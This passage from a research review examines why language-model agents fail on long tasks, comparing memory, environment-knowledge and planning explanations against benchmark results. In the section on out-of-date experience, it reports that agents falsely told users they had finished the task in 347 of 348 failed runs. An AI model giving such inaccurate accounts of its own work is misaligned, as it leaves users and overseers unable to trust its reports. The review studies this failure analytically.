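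The standard agent's actions got worse as its record grew. In Blocksworld, the environment could carry out fewer than 10% of its actions after step 20, compared with more than 80% of HiAgent's. Only unfinished puzzles reach step 20, so these were probably the harder ones. HiAgent's summaries also remove earlier failed commands from view, so the difference could be due to less self-conditioning rather than better memory for facts.

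### Context-Folding: teaching the agent to tidy up

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let the agent decide when to open and close a subtask, using two extra tools. "Branch" starts a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" ends it with a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes everything the agent did inside the branch and keeps only the message. An agent trying to identify a musician can read a dozen web pages in a branch and bring back one name with the evidence for it. A ReAct agent chooses each action based on its whole history, while a folding agent uses F(history), where F removes the steps inside every finished branch.

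The agent plans in the main thread and does the bulky work in branches, which can't contain further branches. When training rewarded only correct final answers, the agent often ran long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and started the next one in the same branch. So the team added penalties for filling more than half of the main context with work that belonged in branches, for straying from a branch's subtask, and for failed tool calls.

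The tests ran Seed-OSS-36B, a 2025 model, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. All agent training used reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Context limit | Research, untrained | Research, trained | Programming, untrained | Programming, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32K tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| ReAct | 327K tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
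| Summary whenever the context is full | 32K, with up to 10 summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding, without the penalties | 32K, with up to 10 branches | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with the penalties | 32K, with up to 10 branches | Not applicable | 62.0% | Not applicable | 58.0% |

Without training, folding scored about six points lower on both tests than keeping the whole record in a large window. With training and the added penalties, it scored 8 points higher on research questions, a difference of 12 questions, and 0.6 points higher on programming, a difference of three problems. The trained folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls as the trained ReAct agent with the large window, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, the version published at a 2026 conference, makes the more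 modest claim in its abstract that folding matches the baselines with up to ten times less active context.

The comparison with automatic summaries is more useful for assessing the memory explanation. Both methods had the same limits on context and total tokens, but folding summarised when a subtask ended, while the automatic method summarised when space ran out, which could be in the middle of a subtask. With the same ordinary training, folding scored 4 points higher on research and 1.4 points higher on programming. Summarising at subtask boundaries therefore had a small advantage, though part of it could come from the planning that branches require.

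### When extra memory makes things worse

If agents fail because they forget, letting them write notes should help. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass@1* with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They ran each task with a plain ReAct agent and with one that could also write notes. The harness inserted all the notes into the instructions at the start of every later prompt.

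They scored the agents with their Graceful Degradation Score, which gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and an agent's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes correctly. In one task, the agent must find out why a program makes too many database queries (0.25), reduce their number (0.35), keep the data intact (0.20) and pass the supplied tests (0.20). An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80, but it would score 0 on a pass-or-fail measure.

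On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notebook helped none of the ten models. Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14, Mistral Small 3.2 lost 0.13, Qwen3 30B lost 0.08 and Mistral Nemo lost 0.06. The other six lost 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as neutral, but they label a drop of 0.03 neutral for DeepSeek V3 and harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. A more cautious count is four models clearly harmed and six roughly unchanged.

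The notebook was added to a context that still held the full history, so the notes mostly repeated information the agent already had. Writing a note also used up a step, and the growing notebook took up part of a fixed budget of 120,000 input tokens per run. Khanal and colleagues blame the harm on this use of steps and tokens, although they didn't test whether a larger budget would eliminate it. Their result is strong evidence against adding notes to a complete record. HiAgent and Context-Folding instead replace the record.

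AgentSpec tested memory that selects what the model sees. In DeliveryBench, a simulated city where the agent works as a courier, a ReAct agent using GPT-5 mini (2025) earned an average of 8.54 an hour with a basic memory that returned raw pieces of its history. It earned 30.67 with MemoryBank, which also stores summaries of experience and lessons about the environment. The same change raised the earnings of an agent that planned first from 6.18 to 26.78, so explicit planning didn't remove the need for good memory. Better memory for progress can't explain the whole gain, because lessons about how the city works are also environment knowledge.

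The benefit also depended on training. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on deliveries in two ways. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a ReAct agent built on the model earned 5.62 with the basic memory and 4.03 with MemoryBank. When training included a summary of the history every eight actions, the agent earned 5.83 with the basic memory and 7.07 with MemoryBank. As with folding, the model made better use of a condensed history after training with one.

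### Finding twelve records instead of four

Saving facts outside the context protects them from being cut, but the agent still has to find them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, measured how much harder this gets when a task needs more of them. (They are a separate group from the Wang-led teams behind HORIZON and FLARE.)

They built ten simulated phones, each with more than a year of messages, appointments, files and orders. A memory system stored each phone's records up to a certain date. The phones then kept changing, so some old information survived only in memory and some new information existed only on the phones. In one task, the agent has to work out how many days separated a meeting's first proposed date, which is only in memory, from its confirmed date, which is only on the phone.

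The team took the tasks that needed old records no longer on the phone and divided them into three equal groups by the number of records required. With ordinary retrieval, which returns up to ten stored entries that best match each query, success fell steeply as tasks required more records.

| Model (2026) | 1–7 records | At least 12 records | Fall | Fall when given the right records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
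| Qwen3.8-Max | 69.6% | 19.6% | 50.0 points | 13.6 points |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 49.0% | 6.5% | 42.5 points | 12.8 points |

When the team put the right records in the context at the start, most of the decline disappeared. The records' age made little difference. Retrieval was a bigger problem than storage. Six of the eight memory systems kept over 90% of the required records, but even with the best systems, agents retrieved only about half. Of all the required records, MemOS stored 98%, but Qwen3.8-Max retrieved only 18% from it.

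Retrieval errors compound just as action errors do. If an agent had a 95% chance of finding each record independently, it would find every record 81% of the time in a task that needs four, and 54% of the time in a task that needs twelve. An agent can therefore fail more often on tasks with more subtasks even if it is no worse at finding each record.

The experiment is limited as evidence about ReAct agents in two ways. The memory came from before the task began, so the agents hadn't forgotten anything during the run. Supplying the records also did more than improve the agents' memory, because it saved them search steps and showed them which information mattered. Even with the right records, the success rate of UI-Venus-2-9B, a smaller model, fell from 52.9% to 13.0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in carrying out the tasks.

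### Larger context windows

Larger context windows have reduced the damage from cutting the agent's record. In the Context-Folding tests, giving the untrained ReAct agent 327,000 tokens instead of 32,000 raised its success rate by 19 points on research and 12 on programming. The agent made 3.8 tool calls per research question with the small window and 10.8 with the large one, so it probably ran out of room before finishing when the window was small. Stronger models also cope well with a plain long record. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 79.3% on research and 71.8% on programming as an ordinary ReAct agent with the large window, well above every version of the smaller model tested.

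Some evidence suggests that context length isn't the main problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on the same simple operations, such as updates to several account balances, in three formats. One format kept the full conversation, another kept only recent turns and a carried-over state, and the third put all the operations in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full conversation, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with the single message. If context length were the main cause, shortening the conversation should have slowed the decline.

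Mittal attributes the agents' decline to the number of steps. But the shortened conversation also left out the model's earlier work, so the steeper decline in that condition may itself be a memory failure. The tests had at most 32 operations and used mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. The results are a good reason not to cut context carelessly, but they are weak evidence about records hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

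Agents can fail to use information in a long record. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when researchers placed the same task in a longer history, although the relevant information was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves; less often, they failed to find the information. *Staying on Task* (2026) similarly found that models can fail within their stated capacity because of length, confusing input formats and difficult passages. It recommends numbering the inputs, saving results in sections and splitting the work into smaller units.

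*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long programming projects. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, most of them from resending the accumulated context to the model with every call. One agent made 877 identical tool calls in a row, which shows that agents with room for a very long record can still repeat themselves. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3%. This difference doesn't show that long context caused the failures, because it is small and getting stuck also makes agents use more tokens.

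How much of the record to keep depends on the model. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate context manager for each of several agents answering research questions. After training, the managers kept an average of about 1,900 tokens for DeepSeek, 3,400 for Kimi, 5,200 for Qwen and 7,000 for GLM, all far below the 327,000-token window in the Context-Folding tests. Ordinary summarising made GLM worse because it removed raw details that GLM could use well.

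## The case that agents lack knowledge of the environment

The ReAct agents of 2022 had worked examples of the same kind of task in their prompts, with the right commands in the right order. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, tested how much ReAct depends on such examples. (The paper is the journal version of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*.)

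They kept the ALFWorld games and changed only the two examples in the prompt. In one version, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with stock phrases such as "Take a deep breath". They also renamed objects in the examples, so that a spray bottle became an "aerosolbottle" while the test game kept the old name. In other tests, they replaced one or both examples with examples of a different task, such as heating food instead of washing it. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

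| Model | Standard ReAct | Thoughts moved to the start | Stock phrases as thoughts | Objects renamed | One example from another task | Both from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 47.6% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4-0314 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 13.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7% | 40% | 36.6% | 10% | 20% | 3.3% |
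| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 6.6% |

Moving the thoughts or removing their content often did no harm, and GPT-4-0613 solved 70% of its games when the examples contained no thoughts. But no model solved more than 7% when both examples came from another task. With six examples, one for each type of task, most models scored about as well as with the standard prompt, so success depended on having a matching example somewhere in the prompt.

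Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were copying a similar procedure rather than reasoning. That only partly fits the knowledge explanation. An example of heating food doesn't show the command for washing a lettuce, so the agent may not have known it. But the tasks share up to 80% of their actions, and placing two objects uses the same commands as placing one. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate still dropped from 52% to 9% when it saw only examples of placing one object and had to repeat the procedure for a second.

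### Layout, rules and current state

According to the knowledge explanation, longer tasks expose more of what an agent doesn't know about its environment, because each new subtask can require another search, tool or rule. This explanation applies when an agent can't find a fork because it has never seen it, rather than because it has forgotten where it saw it, which is a memory problem.

The simplest kind of missing knowledge is not knowing the environment's layout. ReAcTree's comparison agent knew what to do with wine but looked for it in the kitchen when the bottle was in a bedroom. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) isolates this problem with 19-by-21 grids that the model uncovers one five-by-five area at a time.

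An agent can also know where everything is without knowing the environment's rules. The ALFWorld agent that tried to pick up a second knife while holding one didn't know that it could carry only one object. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, 40% of the actions that GPT-3.5-Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid, though some of these were probably slips rather than gaps in knowledge.

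An agent can remember everything correctly and still be wrong about the current state of its environment. If someone moves the lettuce from the table to the fridge while the agent is in another room, its record of the lettuce's location will be out of date.

When an agent doesn't know the layout, the number of extra actions it needs grows quickly with the number of subtasks. In a kitchen with 20 closed cupboards that each take two actions to check, finding one object takes 21 actions on average, over three times as many as the six needed to fetch, wash and place it. An agent that searches afresh for each of three objects needs 63 search actions on average, which is more than many harnesses allow for a whole task. If it remembers everything it sees and the objects are in different cupboards, it needs about 32. Checking every cupboard in advance takes 40, which would be wasteful for one object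 but reasonable for several if the agent's memory is unreliable.

### MAP: exploring before acting

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, built an agent that explores before it starts its task. It works in three stages.

1. The agent practises on training tasks, retries the ones it fails and writes down general rules, such as the format of each command and common causes of errors. It does this once for each environment, with a few human-made runs as a starting point.
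2. At the start of a new task, the agent explores and writes a map of where things are and what it can do with them. It stops when it has learnt no new facts for three steps and is mostly revisiting familiar states, or after 15 steps at most.
3. The agent carries out the task one action at a time, with the rules and the map in its context.

MAP's last stage is a ReAct agent with more information, so MAP tests the effect of knowledge without adding an explicit plan. Liu and colleagues gave the baseline ReAct agent as many steps as MAP had for mapping and acting combined. They also removed parts of the system to see which knowledge helped. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld for three sizes of Qwen3, a 2025 model, with thinking switched on.

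| Agent | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.5% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Mapping while acting | 61.9% | 74.6% | 80.7% |
| General rules, no map of the room | 55.0% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
| Map of the room, no general rules | 64.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% |
| MAP without the layout | 56.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| MAP without what objects allow | 62.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| Full MAP | 71.5% | 78.0% | 84.0% |

Knowing the layout mattered more than knowing what can be done with the objects. Giving the models general rules without a map raised the larger models' scores by two or three points and lowered the smallest model's score. This makes sense for ALFWorld, where the commands are few and familiar but objects can be anywhere.

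The gain over ReAct shrank from 13 points to under 6 as the model grew, and newer models had little room to improve. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, rose from 96.6% to 99.6%. It gained more in ScienceWorld, rising from 32.3% to 41.2%, but still failed most of those tasks even with a better map. ALFWorld scores also depend heavily on the prompt and harness. ReAct with GPT-4o solved about three quarters of the games in this study, while Bhambri and colleagues recorded no successes for that model with any prompt.

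Success stopped improving after about ten exploratory steps, and Liu and colleagues found that the agent used about as many total turns and tokens as ReAct, or fewer, because it wasted fewer actions later. However, the step limit doesn't appear to include the practice on training tasks. Exploring is also harmless in ALFWorld, whereas an agent that tries out buttons on a live shopping site may order something. The main results don't separate tasks by their number of subtasks, so they show that maps help, but not that they help more on longer tasks.

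The team also trained two 4B models, one on complete MAP runs and the other on the same number of expert runs that went straight to the goal. They then moved the target object partway through each game, so the agent's knowledge of the current state became wrong. The model trained on expert runs fell from 78.2% to 64.8%, while the one trained on MAP runs fell from 87.1% to 79.5%. The MAP-trained model went back to exploring in 80.9% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the other model.

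Poor exploration can be worse than none. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore without a task and measured coverage, the share of important places, objects and states they found. It then gave what they had learnt to a fixed agent, whose success rate sometimes fell. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, perhaps because it rewards going straight to the goal. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs that first sample widely and then use the best result beat language models on all its tasks. In one task, a search for the highest point on a landscape, the model often settled on a nearby peak and spent the rest of its budget searching near it.

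### Exploration and exploitation errors

An agent can fail because it explored too little or because it misused what it had found, and a failed run doesn't directly show which. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built grid maps on which a program can often distinguish these errors (*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*).

The agent sees only its own square and the directions in which it can move. Some squares contain subtasks, and completing one may require completing others first. The subtasks have random codes for names, so the agent can't guess their order. If it reaches a subtask too early, it has to come back later.

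At each step, the metric determines what a sensible agent could be doing.

| Situation | Sensible action | A mistake counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows of no subtask it can complete now | Visit new squares | Exploration error |
| The agent can complete the final goal and knows where it is | Go there | Exploitation error |
| The agent knows of other subtasks it can complete, and no reachable squares are new | Go to one of them | Exploitation error |
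| The agent knows of such subtasks, and some reachable squares are new | Either | Both |

A move is a mistake if it brings the agent closer to none of its sensible destinations. With several destinations, an agent could go back and forth forever, each time getting closer to one of them. The metric therefore also keeps a score for repetition since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts crossings between the same two neighbouring squares beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same square beyond the second. Going into a dead end and back out does not raise S, but any move that does raise S counts as a mistake.

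Take a corridor of three squares that the agent has already seen.

| Step | Square | What the agent repeats | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | | 0 |
| 1 | Middle | | 0 |
| 2 | Right | | 0 |
| 3 | Middle | | 0 |
| 4 | Left | | 0 |
| 5 | Middle | Third visit to the middle and third crossing from left to middle or back | 2 |
| 6 | Right | Third crossing from middle to right or back | 3 |

The agent may check the right-hand end once and return. Its mistake is to set off there again at step 5.

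Park and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 as ReAct agents. On a logarithmic scale, exploration errors accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the goal every time.

Part of this result follows from the design, because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found. An agent that finds almost nothing also has few chances to misuse what it knows. But telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while telling it to prioritise known subtasks lowered the rate to 50%. Too little exploration therefore caused some of its failures.

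Another test complicates the claim that agents fail because they lack knowledge of the environment. At every turn, the harness added a summary of which squares the agent had visited, which neighbouring squares were new and which subtasks it could complete. The agent had already received all of this information, yet GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Much of what the metric records as poor exploration therefore happened because the agent failed to keep track of what it had already explored.

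General knowledge can partly make up for missing knowledge of a particular environment. When Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate on four maps rose from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. An agent trained on many recipes can predict the next step, but only if the kitchen works in the usual way.

### When the rules are missing

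*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that missing knowledge can be the main obstacle. It introduces 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player learns to build a bridge, then finds it too short for the next level. By experimenting, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol while building the bridge makes it three times as long.

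The standard harness prompts the model for one action at a time and requires no explicit plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, won 18 of the 70 games this way. It won 69 after the team gave it a short description of each game's rules and goal, without any strategy or sequence of moves.

Gemini still had to choose and carry out every action in those games, so neither planning nor execution can have been the main obstacle to winning them. But Battleday and colleagues designed the games to make discovery difficult, so the result doesn't show how often missing rules cause failure elsewhere. Supplying the rules also kept Gemini's context short, because it no longer needed long experiments. The team noticed that Gemini seemed to get worse as its context grew, so some of the gain could have come from the shorter context.

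Stronger models discovered more for themselves. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without being given the rules. Commercial agent software with file and coding tools did not improve results in the three comparisons that used the same model on the hardest games.

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of hidden rules. In their Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a ten-by-ten board with up to five kinds of symbol. Each kind has a hidden effect on the agent's score or energy, which may depend on position or the number of steps taken. The agent can restart as often as it likes, and at the end must state what each symbol does. A language model marks the answer, with 20 points for each rule.

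GLM-4.5, a 2025 model, scored a smaller share of the points as the number of rules grew. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published figures.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible points | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Tool calls | 46 | 70 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
| Points earned | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Tool calls per rule | 46 | 35 | 28 | 22 | 18 |

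GLM-4.5 missed about two thirds of the points even when there was only one rule to find, which counts against Luo and colleagues' conclusion that agents struggle mainly with long horizons and not with individual rules. With more rules, it earned almost exactly the same number of points, so its percentage fell only because the maximum rose. It also spent fewer calls on each rule, although it had no limit on exploration. These results suggest that the agent finds a little and stops too soon, rather than learning each rule easily and then losing track.

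Forcing the agent to continue didn't help much. With all five rules, its average score peaked at 7.3 points with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. People did better than the models in all three UltraHorizon environments. In one, the player breeds alien organisms with three sets of genes to work out how they inherit traits. Luo and colleagues report that people averaged 47.5 points there, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with a fixed number of experiments, scored 14.0. These results are for 2025 models, and scores on similar tests have since risen sharply.

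### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played without instructions on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who has misunderstood one rule will keep having trouble. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March.

The scoring makes such figures look worse than simple success rates would. According to *Schema* (2026), level l has a weight of l, and an agent that completes it in a actions earns (h/a)² times that weight, where h is the number of actions a person needed on a first attempt. This multiplier can't exceed 1.15, and a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the first two levels of a three-level game with twice as many actions as a person scores (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 6, or 12.5%. One that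 finishes every level with ten times as many actions scores 1%. An agent can therefore score very low because it explored inefficiently, even if it discovered the rules.

MAP helped on these games as well. With ReAct, Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero throughout. Exploring first improved its results in 22 of the 25 public games, and in the six for which Liu and colleagues give details in their main results, it reached between two and four levels and scored 3% to 12%. The public games are a weak test of exploration, however. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that strategies without any real exploration could succeed in every one of them, and that a single blind action was enough in ten. (This presumably refers to finishing a first level, since models have had great difficulty with whole games.)

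Some of the difficulty also comes from reading the grid. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short lines of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark. An agent that can't tell which squares form an object will have trouble working out what the object does.

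Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The model turned its observations into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

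GPT-6 Astra had equally little information about the games at the start with either harness. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model saved, while the other preserved its reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. For this model, most of the remaining difficulty was therefore in retaining its findings. A strong agent can now succeed in an unfamiliar environment, at least in small games that allow it to experiment.

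### Experience that has gone out of date

Knowledge from earlier tasks can also mislead an agent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six recent models use a simple calendar, task list and mail program, then changed one detail without telling them. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The program still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so it stored a meeting without participants.

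Each agent first completed a similar task itself, on either the current version or the other one. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 97–100% of the later tasks, regardless of how many they had done before. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded less often as they gained more of it.

| Earlier tasks | Success with out-of-date experience |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 26% |

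In separate tests with complete documentation, agents with no earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time. They looked things up when they needed to, but experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Agents with out-of-date experience told the user they had done the task in 347 of 348 failed runs.

Experience helped when the documentation was incomplete, for instance when it didn't specify whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority on a four-point scale. Agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of outdated experience just by wiping an agent's memory, because that would erase valid experience too.

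Agents also fail to use information they already have. They often wrote "attendees" when the tool description in their context listed "guests", and about half of such runs failed. Announcing that the program had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agent in the request to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the documentation was complete, but only from 23% to 25% when it was incomplete. Telling it to read back the stored result and correct any errors worked better overall, with success rates of 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience.

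Xu and colleagues tested short, separate tasks and one silent change at a time. An agent that calls the same tool for many subtasks would build up a similar history within a single run, but that history could mislead it only if the tool changed before the run ended. The risk is greater for agents that carry notes from one job to the next. When the agents stored their experience as memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts, out-of-date experience still lowered success by 20 to 30 points compared with valid experience.

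## Whether a plan helps when the model and budget stay the same

A planning agent that beats a ReAct agent often has other advantages. ReAcTree had two memory stores, and Plan-and-Act's planner was trained on about 15,000 generated plans. To isolate the effect of a plan, a researcher has to give both agents the same model, tools, memory aids, number of attempts and amount of computation.

Computation is the hardest of these to equalise. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gave five agent designs the same limit of 50 tool calls for diagnosing faults in cloud systems, but didn't count the model calls that agents used for planning. Li and colleagues did count planning calls, but a planning method called TAPE still wrote about 18,900 tokens per game, more than twice as many as a ReAct agent that made roughly the same number of calls. *Prefix Executability* (2026) kept the model, tools and step limit fixed,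 and compared a ReAct agent that had a plan in its prompt with an agent that also checked and revised the plan. The second agent used 3% more tokens with GPT-5.4 and 12% more with GPT-4.1, so the two agents differed in computation as well as in how they handled the plan.

### ReAct, a plan in the prompt and enforced plans

Oota and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested three 2026 models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B) on all 134 ALFWorld games, 1,341 Mind2Web tasks, all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and 204 WebArena tasks. They ran each condition three times, with the same tools and a limit of 24 environment steps.

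The plain ReAct agent received only the task. For the second condition, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and the harness added it to the prompt of the same ReAct agent. In the third condition, the harness enforced the plan in one of four ways:

- Predefined: up to eight subtasks, fixed from the start.
- Sequential: usually two to five subtasks, open to revision after each result.
- Hierarchical: up to four subgoals for separate workers, with further splits to a depth of three levels.
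- Search: up to four different plans, each tried from a fresh start. A judge then picks the best attempt, using criteria written from the task description alone.

The team ran all four types on every task. The table shows which type succeeded most often for each model and benchmark, and the result when the model itself chose the type for each task.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | Plan in the prompt | Best enforced type | Model's own choice of type |
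|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (search) | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 79.6% (search) | 66.7% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 60.0% (hierarchical) | 56.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% (search) | 5.1% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.2% (search) | 3.4% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.7% (predefined) | 11.3% |
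| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 41.5% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) | 31.3% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% (hierarchical) | 25.7% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% (search) | 46.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2% | 33.8% | 57.7% (search) | 40.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8% | 30.4% | 37.8% (hierarchical) | 43.2% |

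Adding a plan to the prompt raised the score in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, for an average gain of less than one percentage point. On Mind2Web it lowered task success for all three models, and DeepSeek's successes fell by about a third. Enforced plans did much better, at least when the researchers could pick the best type after seeing the results.

The advantage of enforced plans grew with task length. On short ALFWorld tasks, several methods did about equally well. On longer ones, performance fell sharply in both ReAct conditions but less with hierarchical plans and search, especially with DeepSeek and Qwen. WebArena showed a similar pattern. On Mind2Web, every method did worse on longer tasks, but enforced plans usually matched or beat a plan in the prompt. The planning explanation predicts this, although the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Expert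 solutions in ALFWorld average 3.8 steps for the shortest kind of task and 8.7 for the longest, which has two objects to place.

### Agents stop following longer plans

Oota and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether agents followed the plan in their prompt by matching the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counts as following the plan if the agent carries out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it does other things in between. The table gives the share of runs that did so, as a range across the three models.

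| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |

Some of this decline is built into the measure, because a longer plan gives the agent more steps to miss. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps. If it were as likely to follow each step of a longer plan as each step of a shorter one, it would follow about 24% of plans with six or seven steps. It followed 21%. Gemma's rate fell much more steeply, to 5%, compared with the 36% predicted by the same calculation.

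The percentages are unreliable. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, which gives a kappa of only 0.35. The program's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34. It is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan when, for example, the plan is to take a mug from the countertop and the agent has to visit two countertops to find one. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision in a game where objects are hidden.

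Plans that scored higher with a judge model didn't lead to much more success either. The judge scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 and was not shown what happened next. DeepSeek's prompted plans averaged 2.84, as high as any of its enforced plans, but the agent solved only 48% of the games. Its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to 91% success in the runs that the judge scored. Within each type of plan, the correlation between a plan's score and success on that task never exceeded 0.18. However, most plans scored close to the maximum, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little. The judge also had no information about where the objects were, so it could give a high score to a plan that would send the agent to the wrong room.

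### Testing the 92%

DeepSeek's rise in ALFWorld from 44% to 92% overstates what a user could expect from planning, because the researchers identified search as the best type of plan from its results on the same games. When DeepSeek had to choose a type for each game in advance, it solved 72%, which was no better than chance. It would have solved about 74.5% if it had chosen each type equally often but assigned the types to games at random. Oota and colleagues ran this test on ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the model did not reliably match the type to the task in any of them. Showing DeepSeek eight example tasks, each with the type of plan that had worked, raised its score to 79%.

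Search also makes several attempts, averaging 3.3 per game for DeepSeek in ALFWorld. So the team ran the plain ReAct agent three times on each task and had the same kind of judge pick one attempt. They also recorded how often at least one of the three succeeded, which is the score with a perfect judge. The last two columns below show hierarchical plans, which make only one attempt per run.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct, once | ReAct, judge picks from 3 | ReAct, any of 3 succeeds | Search, judge picks | Hierarchical, once | Hierarchical, any of 3 succeeds |
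|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% | 84.0% | 96.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 71.4% | 89.6% |
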